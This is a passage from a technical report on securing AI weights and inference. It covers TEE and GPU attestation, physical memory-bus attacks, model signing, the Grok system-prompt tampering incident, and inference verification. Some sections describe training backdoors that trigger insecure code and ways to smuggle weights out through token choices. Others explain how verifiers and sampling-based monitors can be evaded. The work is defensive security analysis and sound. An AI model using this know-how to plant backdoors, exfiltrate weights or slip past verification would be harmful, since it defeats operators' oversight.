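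Moving the service to the model owner's own machine removes the provider from the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, because the owner's staff can still edit it, and an attacker might bribe or hack one of them. Requiring two people to approve every edit, like the 2-of-3 signing scheme described earlier, would reduce that risk. The owner also has to write code to validate attestation documents, and a mistake in that code could let a malicious image pass.

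In the third arrangement, the TEE generates the key and never releases it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It is awkward to run because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key exists only in encrypted memory and a power cut would erase it. The company would probably need several enclaves in different buildings that check one another's attestation and share the key, and a plan in case they all fail.

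In each arrangement, the company should log every release of the key. For its riskiest models, it could also keep the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights. If the service is connected for one hour twice a month, an attacker with a stolen credential can use it only during those two hours.

### What a GPU's attestation covers

The documents described so far come from the host, while the weights end up on the accelerator. Intel notes that the CPU and the GPU have independent TEEs, so a customer needs evidence about each. It offers a joint service with NVIDIA that checks both.

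NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Gu and colleagues examined the process on an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. At startup the GPU combines a secret from the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestation reports, so different firmware should produce a different key. The report lists the driver and firmware versions and has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A verifier in the confidential virtual machine downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares the records with them. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into service.

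Neither account lists the customer's operator binaries among the measured components. The GPU would therefore produce the same passing report whether the company had loaded the correct attention operator or the one with 0.125. Evidence about the operator has to come from the CPU side, where the measurement covers the signed loader and, through it, the operators the loader accepts.

The verifier also depends on NVIDIA at every step, since NVIDIA issues the certificates, reports whether they are still valid and publishes the reference values. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts NVIDIA to make the chip, but less comfortable for a government that regards NVIDIA as subject to a rival's laws.

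Gu and colleagues also found that a hostile host can still learn about the GPU's activity when confidential mode is on. The contents of commands between the driver and the GPU are encrypted, but much of the information around them is not, so the host can follow the GPU's activity and may be able to reorder or repeat some commands. The time a transfer takes hints at its size. Of about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, 1,042 still returned data to the host, and NVIDIA has not documented what they do. These leaks concern activity rather than weights or prompts. But Gu and colleagues could not judge the path that carries CUDA programs and their data, including operator binaries, because the software that runs it is closed source.

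### Private inference services and confidential clouds

Several companies have built attestation into AI services for consumers. The idea is the same as for the weights, but here the user's phone encrypts the prompt so that only approved code can read it.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. Its servers use Apple's own chips, and an iPhone sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public transparency log. Apple publishes the software images of its production releases, and researchers can run them on a Mac. Outsiders can therefore examine the programs that may receive a request, but they have to trust Apple's chips to measure those programs accurately.

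In April 2025, Meta described Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. It combines confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode. In the design, a third party keeps the log of approved software hashes, so Meta cannot quietly add an entry for one user as long as the third party is honest.

Google's version is Private AI Compute, which eWEEK's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* compares with Apple's. It has the most detailed outside review of the three considered here. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues at the security company NCC Group, summarises 100 person-days of work that Google paid for. On the CPU side, requests pass through servers with AMD-based TEEs. The model runs on TPUs, on a hardened platform that Google describes as comparable to a typical TEE. The Hacker News'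 *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists the lack of shell access to the TPU platform among the protections.

In this design, the phone holds a fixed public key, and Google's internal key store holds the private key. The key store decrypts a request only for a server that presents a token from Borg's central controller, which issues the token only after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore doesn't have to judge the attestation itself, and users' privacy depends on the controller's admission check.

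Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection against a malicious insider, because no single administrator can extract their data. Google as an organisation still could, for example by making the controller issue a token to a modified server that copies prompts elsewhere. They regard this as unavoidable, since the TPU must handle the data unencrypted and Google makes the TPU.

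The review found modest problems. Timing patterns in the relay that hides users' network addresses could identify a user under certain conditions, though Google replied that the traffic of many users creates enough noise to make this hard. Attackers could also overload parts of the system. The encryption protocol did not cover the full record of its opening messages, a flaw with undetermined consequences. The review excluded the AMD-based TEE platform and the phone apps.

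At the time of the review, Google published the hashes of its server programs before running them. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. Until then, an outsider can see the hashes but cannot independently confirm that the servers run the matching programs.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell confidential machines on which other companies can build such services. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, compares them. Its author works for Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, and judges the clouds partly by how well they suit that purpose.

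Microsoft places its own software layer between the hardware and the customer's virtual machine. The hardware measures this layer, and the layer attests to the customer's software. Microsoft has published the layer's source, but according to the post, nobody outside the company can confirm that the binary in use was built from it. The customer does get a signature showing that the machine runs in Microsoft's cloud.

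Amazon's Nitro Enclaves produce one signed document that leads directly to Amazon's root certificate, which makes verification simple. But according to the post, the isolation comes from Amazon's own virtualisation layer, without encrypted memory, so it offers little protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon designed the Nitro system to keep its own operators out, and that a third party has reviewed this claim.

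Google Cloud's confidential machines use Intel's or AMD's attestation directly. The customer can confirm that the chip is genuine and that Google signed the startup firmware, but cannot rebuild that firmware from source. The signed reference values also omit some configuration data from the host, and the post cites research in which such data carried code that could read a protected machine's memory. The attestation doesn't show that the machine is in a Google data centre either, and the post's author says he could boot the same firmware in his basement and get an identical-looking result. Google's separate container service, Confidential Space, provides a Google signature, and NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* reports that the service can also use Intel's independent verification service.

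| System | What an outsider can check | Whom the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Published software images, and whether the log lists them | Apple, for the chips and their measurements |
| Meta Private Processing | Hashes in a log kept by a third party | Meta's chip suppliers and the log keeper |
| Google Private AI Compute | Published hashes of server programs | Google as an organisation |
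| Microsoft's confidential machines | That the machine is in Microsoft's cloud, and measurements passed on by Microsoft's layer | Microsoft and the CPU maker |
| Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Measurements of the customer's own image | Amazon |
| Google Cloud's confidential machines | That the CPU is genuine and the firmware is Google's | Google and the CPU maker |

### Physical attacks on TEEs

The processors behind most of these systems encrypt whatever they write to memory. In September and October 2025, researchers showed that someone who can attach a device between the processor and its memory can break this encryption. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Its designers had accepted this because they assumed nobody would be watching the connection. Someone who is watching can match repeated patterns to known data.

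WireTap, published on 30 September 2025, broke the assumption for Intel's older SGX technology on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published on 28 October, did the same for DDR5 memory and for Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. According to the forum post, the equipment for either attack cost about $1,000 or less, and the work took under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. A related attack, Battering RAM, redirected memory accesses and could both read and change protected data.

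The most serious result was the theft of attestation keys. The TEE.fail researchers used a stolen key to forge an Intel document with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification software accepted it at the highest level of trust. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys can also undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode, allowing an attacker to run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

If a company releases keys based on attestation, tampering with one machine can expose data that was never on it. Suppose the company's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor that reports an approved measurement. A thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to sign a document containing the approved measurement and his own public key. The service would send him the data key, and if he also had a copy of the encrypted weights, he could decrypt them without entering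 the company's data centre.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix for the bus attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that such physical attacks are out of scope. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel acknowledges that its memory encryption provides only limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against someone with physical access. It recommends an integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats the attacks as out of scope and promises no mitigation. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

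AMD released fixes in December 2025 for a different attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack also needs physical access and lies outside AMD's threat model. An update cannot remove the weakness in the memory encryption, which lasts as long as the hardware does.

The remaining defences are control over the building and knowledge of which chips are in it. A company that runs its own data centres can record the identity of every processor it installs and have the key service reject attestation documents from any other. A thief can then no longer use a server at home and has to tamper with one of the company's own machines, past its guards and cameras. Intel suggests something similar, in which platform owners use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. It has also specified a way for an operator to sign for the processors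 in its custody, but according to the forum post, the tools had not yet shipped. Several blockchain networks that had relied on attestation alone responded to the attacks by restricting who could join.

However, a technician who already has a reason to be in the room could easily have fifteen minutes. The company needs two people present whenever anyone opens a server, seals that reveal tampering, and new keys for any machine whose custody is in doubt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's recommendations for SL4 and above call for TEEs with protection against physical attacks. Chip makers say the processors on sale do not provide that protection against an attacker who can reach the memory connection, so the company has to rely on the building's physical security. Connections between GPUs also need physical protection. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread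 on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted traffic in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, though the necessary equipment may be hard to obtain.

Guards do not stop attacks that need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a flaw that let a malicious host read the memory of confidential machines and forge attestation reports. AMD's design relied on the motherboard's firmware to lock certain memory settings, even though AMD treats that firmware as untrusted, and a hostile version could skip the step. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a host inferred sensitive data from how a protected program used shared parts of the processor. Intel says the software inside the TEE should follow its guidance on avoiding such patterns. Serving programs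 and their libraries would have to be written to follow that guidance, and an attestation document does not show whether they were.

### Verification by auditors and states

An AI developer that owns its data centre is the party best placed to tamper with the machines, which is a problem if an auditor or a foreign government wants proof of what they compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes fitting accelerators with an auditable "guarantee processor" that monitors their use, inside an enclosure that protects it from tampering. Cloud providers could vouch for workloads under domestic rules, but an international agreement may have no party that all sides trust to inspect them. The proposal, known as flexHEG, would use open designs, check rules automatically without revealing the developer's code or data, and accept new rules only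 with the approval of agreed parties. To verify past work, the enclosure needs only to show signs of tampering that inspectors would find, but to enforce limits on future work, it would have to disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne want the system ready by 2027, but they estimate that changes built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier development. They therefore see promise in replacing a part that is easier to change, such as the accelerator's network controller, which could check the data going in and out without relying on data reported by the chip about its work.

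## Linking model weights, prompts and outputs to approved software

Attestation can show a customer that a server is running the approved serving program, but that program behaves differently with different weights, sampling settings or system prompts (the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation). Even if a company signs every operator binary on its servers, unapproved files can still determine most of the model's behaviour.

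Sampling settings are a simple example. The serving program divides the model's scores for possible next tokens by a number called the temperature, then turns them into probabilities with softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 73% and 27% at a temperature of 2. Changing that one digit in a settings file makes the model pick the less likely token more than twice as often.

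There is no good public count of how many AI companies review or sign each of these inputs, so the last column of the table relies on the few practices that companies and researchers have described.

| Input | What it changes | Review and signing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearly everything the model can do | Some publishers sign them |
| Adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the weights for one purpose | Style, knowledge or willingness to refuse | Tools can sign it, but struggle to attest to an adapter and its base model together |
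| System prompt | Tone, topics and rules | xAI had a review process in 2025, and somebody got around it |
| Sampling settings | How predictable the answers are | Google reviews startup settings, but many services let users choose some values |
| Safety filters, separate programs or models that block some requests and answers | Which answers reach the user | The code can go through the normal pipeline, but thresholds and on-off switches are configuration |

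### The change to Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of that service, according to the company statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

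xAI acknowledged the change the next day. It called the modification unauthorised and said that somebody had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or explain how they did it. Whatever the method, Grok's production system accepted a prompt that had not passed review, so the rule that prompts need review was not one the software could fully enforce.

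In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change, and to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI was setting up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. This was the company's second such incident. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too.

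Little is known about xAI's later practice. The Decoder (2025) confirms that Grok's prompts appeared on GitHub and reports that xAI reversed changes to them after the chatbot gave racist answers. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders find bad instructions, but it does not prove that Grok receives the published text. Proving that would require the server's attestation to cover the prompt.

A company could enforce review by treating the prompt like an operator binary. Two people approve it, the signing service signs it with a version number, and the serving program rejects any prompt without a valid signature. The serving program has to make this check itself each time it loads a prompt, because companies often change prompts while the program is running and an admission check covers only what a job starts with. The company should also keep the previous signed prompt available, so that staff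 can undo a bad change at any hour without skipping review.

Prompts are easier to read than code, but their effects are harder to predict. A reviewer can't tell from reading "Answer briefly and with confidence" how often it will lead the model to state a guess as fact. Reviewers therefore need test results as well as the text, such as the model's answers to several hundred fixed questions under the old and new prompts.

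### Signing a model

Weights need different treatment because of their size and the number of files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that a model may consist of weights, configuration files, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and training logs. If the developer signed each file separately, a user would have to fetch and check many signatures, and could end up with a mix of genuine files from different releases.

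CoSAI therefore recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection. The steps are:

1. The producer hashes every file, and hashes very large files in portions so that several processors can share the work.
2. The producer lists each file with its hash in a standard order, and can combine the hashes into one root hash that identifies the model.
3. The producer signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file, so that the method works with any model format.
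4. The user checks the signature and whether their own policy accepts the signer.
5. The user hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the list.

Suppose a manifest lists the hashes of a model's weight files, configuration file and tokenizer. If an insider swaps the tokenizer for one from an older release, the weights are unchanged but the model receives the wrong tokens. The check fails because the tokenizer's hash no longer matches the manifest. A thorough check also rejects files that are not in the manifest, because an extra Python file beside the weights could otherwise introduce the kind of code described earlier.

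CoSAI advises signing model weights as soon as training ends and checking the signature just before the weights are loaded into memory. If a company signs only at publication, an insider can alter the weights after training and the company will sign the altered copy. Google also recommends checking when someone uploads a model to a hub, chooses it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for more training.

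CoSAI recommends a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* describes the format, Model Signing v1.0, as a specification for signing and verifying machine learning models. It supports both Sigstore's short-lived certificates and long-lived keys. According to CoSAI, every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries such a signature, which made NGC the first major model hub to offer this. NVIDIA staff helped write both the specification and the CoSAI paper. The paper mentions adoption by industry partners but gives only NVIDIA as an example, so it is hard to say how far the practice has spread.

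CoSAI describes three maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing.

| Level | What the organisation signs | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files, tied to the identity of their producer | Are these the files that the producer released? |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links between a model and those it came from | Which base model did this fine-tuned model start from? |
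| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Machine-readable claims about training, tests and compliance | May this model run here, given its training data and test scores? |

An organisation at the third level could make its admission check reject any model trained on a dataset the organisation distrusts. This works only if suppliers make claims about which datasets they used, and CoSAI expects that organisations at different levels will have to work together for some time.

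### Adapters and whole releases

Signing gets harder when a company combines parts of a model at run time. It may keep one base model in memory and add a different adapter for each product. Suppose its safety team has trained an adapter that removes the model's refusals, for use in tests. Because the adapter and the base model each have a valid signature, an insider could load them together on a production server and pass both checks.

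*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two Intel Labs researchers, notes that current attestation systems cannot cover such a combination while still letting a verifier check the parts efficiently. One solution would be to sign the combination as a release:

release = H(base model ‖ adapter ‖ system prompt ‖ settings ‖ filter version)

Each term stands for the hash of that part. The company would approve a list of releases, and the serving program would refuse any combination not on it. The test adapter could then run only with the settings that the safety team had approved for it. With 20 adapters, 5 prompts and 4 filter versions, there are 400 possible combinations, but a company probably uses only a few dozen. Values that users may choose, such as the temperature, would need an approved range instead of a hash.

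### The cost of hashing large models

The Intel researchers estimate that a CPU can need tens of minutes to hash a model close to 1 TB. The delay matters most when demand rises suddenly and a company wants new servers to start immediately, which is also when its staff are most tempted to skip the check. The estimate is rough. The researchers also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 model variants of 50 GB each, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At that speed, 100 GB would take about a minute, but their paper gives several minutes.

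Hashing on a GPU is faster because its thousands of units can each hash a different portion of the model. A hash tree then combines the results, as in a transparency log. *Sentry* (2025), by Gan and Ghodsi, reports speedups of up to 269 times for models and 180 times for datasets, but only for the time-critical phases. If those phases take 90% of the total time, a 269-fold speedup makes the whole job only about ten times faster. The Intel researchers also claim to cut the time from minutes to seconds, but they publish no table of measurements.

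Hashing 1 TB of weights on a GPU takes at least about 31 seconds over one connection at 32 GB per second, because the data has to reach the GPU first. A server has to move the weights there anyway, and a model spread over 13 GPUs can use 13 connections, so hashing on the GPU could add very little to the loading time. A hash tree also reduces the work needed after an update. If fine-tuning changes 5 of the 200 weight files, the company rehashes only those 5 and recomputes the hashes above them in the tree.

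The Intel researchers point out that *Sentry* does not attest to the hashing, so an attacker who controls the software around the GPU could falsify the result. Their own framework has the same weakness until it can use a planned hardware link between Intel's TEEs and accelerators. Their example code for PyTorch also hashes the model file and then reads it from disk again to load it, so the file could change between the check and its use. A production version should load the same bytes that it hashed.

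### What a model signature cannot reveal

A signature lets users check whether a model has changed since it was signed. In its case for signing, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, and it would sign the resulting model even if somebody had.

The hardest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An insider could add a few thousand training examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain project. The finished model does well on ordinary tests, the company signs it, and every later check succeeds. Two-party review of the training program would not help, because the program is unchanged.

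Rebuilding a program and comparing hashes can expose tampered code, but this method rarely works for weights. Training depends on random choices and on rounding that varies with the hardware, so a second run with the same program and data usually produces different weights. Repeating a training run can also cost tens of millions of dollars.

If a company learns that a dataset was poisoned, it can use signed claims about training data to find every model trained on it. A signed test score shows only how the model did on that test, and a test without the trigger will miss a backdoor. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But its claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" goes too far, since a producer can sign a carelessly trained model.

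### Checking that an output came from the stated model

Signing a model also proves nothing about any particular answer. A provider could load the right weights for an audit and then serve a cheaper version, or a fault could spoil the answers after the files have passed their checks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of outside companies that served the model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61 to 72% of the time on rough measures of how the model called external tools.

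Inference verification checks that an output came from a stated model and configuration. The strongest form is a mathematical proof of the computation, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

The practical alternative is to run the model again and compare the outputs, but these can differ even when nobody has tampered with anything. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. An accelerator may add numbers in a different order depending on how many users it is serving. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running the same prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model produced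 80 different answers, even though the program always chose the most likely token.

Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates these differences by measuring how far each token is from the one that the verifier would have chosen. Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which comes from a random seed. A verifier with the same weights and seed can recompute every zᵢ. If the provider reports token t and the verifier's own choice is v, the deviation is

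δ = z_v − z_t

Suppose the verifier computes totals of 5.1 for "cat", 5.0 for "dog" and 1.5 for "fish". If the provider's answer has "cat", δ is 0. If it has "dog", δ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "fish", δ is 3.6, which rounding almost certainly could not explain. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold that it has set using honest runs.

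The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the model together and gets the scores for every position in one pass, instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this is three to five times as fast as generation. Rechecking 1% of a service's answers would therefore add roughly 0.2 to 0.3% to the computing time needed to generate them all.

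Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. When the provider and verifier shared a seed, more than 98% of their tokens matched exactly. The table shows how many tokens were needed to distinguish wrong configurations from correct ones almost perfectly.

| Deviation | Tokens needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
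| Weights rounded to 4 bits | About 300 | Token-DiFR |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 2 | Activation fingerprints |
| Stored results for earlier tokens rounded to 8 bits | About 1,000 to 5,000 | Token-DiFR, 8-billion-parameter models |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Token-DiFR, verifier and provider on matching systems |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not reliably detected | Token-DiFR's average score, 30-billion-parameter model on mixed GPUs |

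The last row reflects a choice every verifier has to make about how many kinds of hardware and software to accept as honest. Accepting more kinds means tolerating more variation, which makes small deviations harder to detect. For the largest model, one ordinary serving program differed from another by about as much as the 8-bit rounding did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Giving more weight to rare large deviations restored good detection on mixed GPUs.

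Activation fingerprints are compressed copies of the model's internal numbers, which the provider sends with each answer. They reveal within a few tokens that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but they don't show that the model chose the text. A dishonest provider could write any answer, run the genuine model over it and send a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR is harder to cheat because the sampling seed leaves the provider almost no choice of token.

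Both methods need the weights, so when a company keeps its model secret, only the company or a trusted auditor can use either method. Customers of an open model can already check a provider by requesting answers at temperature zero, which involves no seed, but a dishonest provider could serve those requests properly and cheat on the rest. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

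If the verifier runs the same signed attention operator as the production servers, with the constant 0.125, it makes the same scaling mistake and the tokens match. If it runs an independently written version, the mistake shows up as a persistent deviation. A company could run both kinds of verifier, using identical software to catch small changes and independent software to catch shared faults.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

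An attacker who controls an inference server could leak the model's weights by encoding them in the word choices of normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit this with inference verification. A separate server logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server re-runs a secret random sample of them, and the security team investigates large deviations between the logged answers and the re-runs.

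With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, a free choice of token can carry 17 bits of stolen data. If the verifier would accept only two tokens at a position, the choice carries one bit, and if it would accept only one, the position carries none. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2% of positions have more than one acceptable token. If each of those has two, an attacker averages 0.02 bits per token. The researchers call this a simplified estimate because an attacker might find prompts that allow a choice at more positions.

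Their measured limit is looser. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the information that an attacker could send undetected fell below 0.5% of the original capacity. With 1,000 GB of daily traffic, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The false alarm rate is less clear, because it is below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the introduction. A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and up to 100 at the second, which could determine whether a security team can investigate them. The scoring method also rated about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens in the Qwen model as maximally suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's top few choices. This reduced both the false alarms and how much could leak.

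These limits hold only if the log and the verification server can be trusted, the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will re-run, and there is no other way to get data out of the building. If the server re-runs 1% of answers, an attacker who hides data in 1,000 of them has about a 0.004% chance that the server re-runs none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). An answer that is re-run still passes if it uses only acceptable tokens.

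Inference verification also takes the model and the prompt as given. A backdoored model's harmful answers pass because that model did produce them. Whether the method would have caught the change to Grok depends on where the verifier gets the system prompt. If it reads the prompt from the log of what the model received, it uses the altered prompt and the answers match. If it uses the signed prompt instead, the recomputed tokens would differ, probably starting with the first answer that the new instruction affected.

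### Anthropic's prototype and signed tokens

In a 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company first called the project "provable inference" but renamed it "inference verification" because several methods could give the assurance it wanted.

The original target for this phase of the project was 15 May 2026. On 5 May Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements first. The page mistakenly gave the new date as 15 September until a correction on 29 July. In the October update Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the goal, but it did not say when the prototype was finished.

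While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. Signing would expose a relay that rewrote an answer on its way to the user. But a hijacked inference server with access to the signing key could sign false tokens, so the outputs also need to be checked against the weights. Anthropic says signing has revealed one extremely rare and harmless integrity glitch.

Anthropic has not published the prototype's detection rate, false alarm rate or share of traffic checked, so outsiders cannot compare it with the research results. An Anthropic employee co-wrote both the Karvonen and Rinberg papers, but the company does not identify the method it uses. The reported check concerns the weights, and Anthropic does not mention whether it also covers system prompts, sampling settings or safety filters.

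## Requirements in standards, laws and laboratory policies

Most requirements for signed and reviewed code on accelerators have little binding force. Researchers wrote the most detailed ones as advice, and NIST is still preparing its guidance for AI developers. Legislators have mostly let companies choose their own controls. Anthropic, for example, set its own goal and deadline for inference verification, then moved the deadline.

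### RAND's security levels

Starting at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. Nobody must be able to bypass this rule by forcing a submission or editing the files directly. Sensitive code includes anything that can access the weights and any code or configuration that affects the system's security. That covers the serving program, its settings file and probably the attention operator.

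At SL3, a company also keeps a read-only master copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently compares the copies in use with it. The comparison would reveal a program that an insider had replaced, though perhaps only after the program had run for some time.

RAND gives researchers more freedom than the SL5 draft does. At SL3, an authorised researcher may run arbitrary code on the weights if the machine limits how much data can leave. One suggested limit is 1 GB a month for each of perhaps 50 researchers. If a 1 TB model stores each parameter in two bytes, a thief could use a copy with four bits per parameter, which is 250 GB. One researcher would need more than 20 years to extract that much, but 50 together would need five months. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights a year, which is 10 GB for this model. One researcher's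 quota is already 12 GB a year, so a company could not use both figures for a model of this size.

RAND calls for signed code at SL4, where a TEE protects the weights while the model runs. The TEE "will only run prespecified and audited signed code", which decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response. This wording suits a serving program, but a company that trains inside a TEE would have to adapt it to let encrypted checkpoints leave.

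Three other SL4 measures concern code:

- All software must meet SLSA Level 3, and the company must check every dependency separately. RAND calls this a benefit to supply chain security but "far from a guarantee".
- Only approved applications may run on devices with access. RAND doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they have so many dependencies.
- At least 24 hours must pass between the proposal of a change to the code that gives access to the weights and its approval.

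The delay is meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. It works less well at weekends, because if the attacker proposes a change at 11 p.m. on a Friday, the 24 hours end on Saturday night, before most colleagues return to work. Counting only working hours would solve this problem but delay urgent fixes longer.

SL5 includes all of these measures and also restricts who writes the software. The company must build it or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. That would probably rule out an ordinary copy of vLLM. For models in production, RAND proposes a device similar to an HSM that holds the weights and can use them to run or fine-tune the model but cannot output them. The hardware would enforce this limit, so a thief with a stolen signing key should still be unable to extract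 the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device.

RAND intends its levels to help companies and policymakers judge how much protection different measures give, and stresses that they are not a standard. No company has to follow them, and they have no deadline.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, describes it as one of its projects in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a colleague named only as Guy wrote version 0.1 of the standard. They thank, among others, Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.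 Their involvement shows interest from the main laboratories but does not commit any of them.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It is an overlay, a set of additions and settings for the controls in NIST's catalogue. Later versions will connect it to the US military's requirements for secret data in the cloud.

Under control AC-3(2), each organisation decides which commands need two people, with emphasis on operations that involve protected models or their keys. Thiergart and colleagues consider requiring two people especially important because a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Their guidance on code in the weight enclaves requires testing and signing and mentions a full human review process, but it does not set a number of reviewers. If a company left code signing off its AC-3(2)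 list, one person might be able to approve and sign a changed attention operator. The simplest remedy is to add both the approval of enclave code and changes to the signing service's rules to the list.

The draft also affects how companies buy chips. Purchase contracts should list the accelerator's security features as requirements. When the chips arrive, the company should test a sample and check, among other things, that they reject unsigned firmware. A buyer could add an unsigned operator binary to the same test.

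The draft aims for 2028 or 2029, which may be too late for the situation that most worries the task force, in which AI systems do most of a laboratory's research. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, such systems will probably arrive before any laboratory reaches SL5.

### NIST's controls and its plans for AI

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already contains most of the necessary rules. CM-14 blocks the installation of components that lack a signature from an approved certificate, and CM-5(4) requires two people to authorise changes to components. The organisation chooses which components each control covers, so a laboratory could list operator binaries under both.

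According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, US federal contractors must implement the SP 800-53 catalogue under procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. These rules do not apply to laboratories without federal contracts.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) outlined a series of overlays that would adapt the catalogue to AI. One volume explains the method, and four cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The developer volume matters most for accelerator code, but NIST started with predictive AI, using examples such as forecasting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. The provisional list of controls for the predictive AI volume includes software integrity (SI-7), change control (CM-3) and provenance (SR-4), but not SI-7(15) or dual authorisation.

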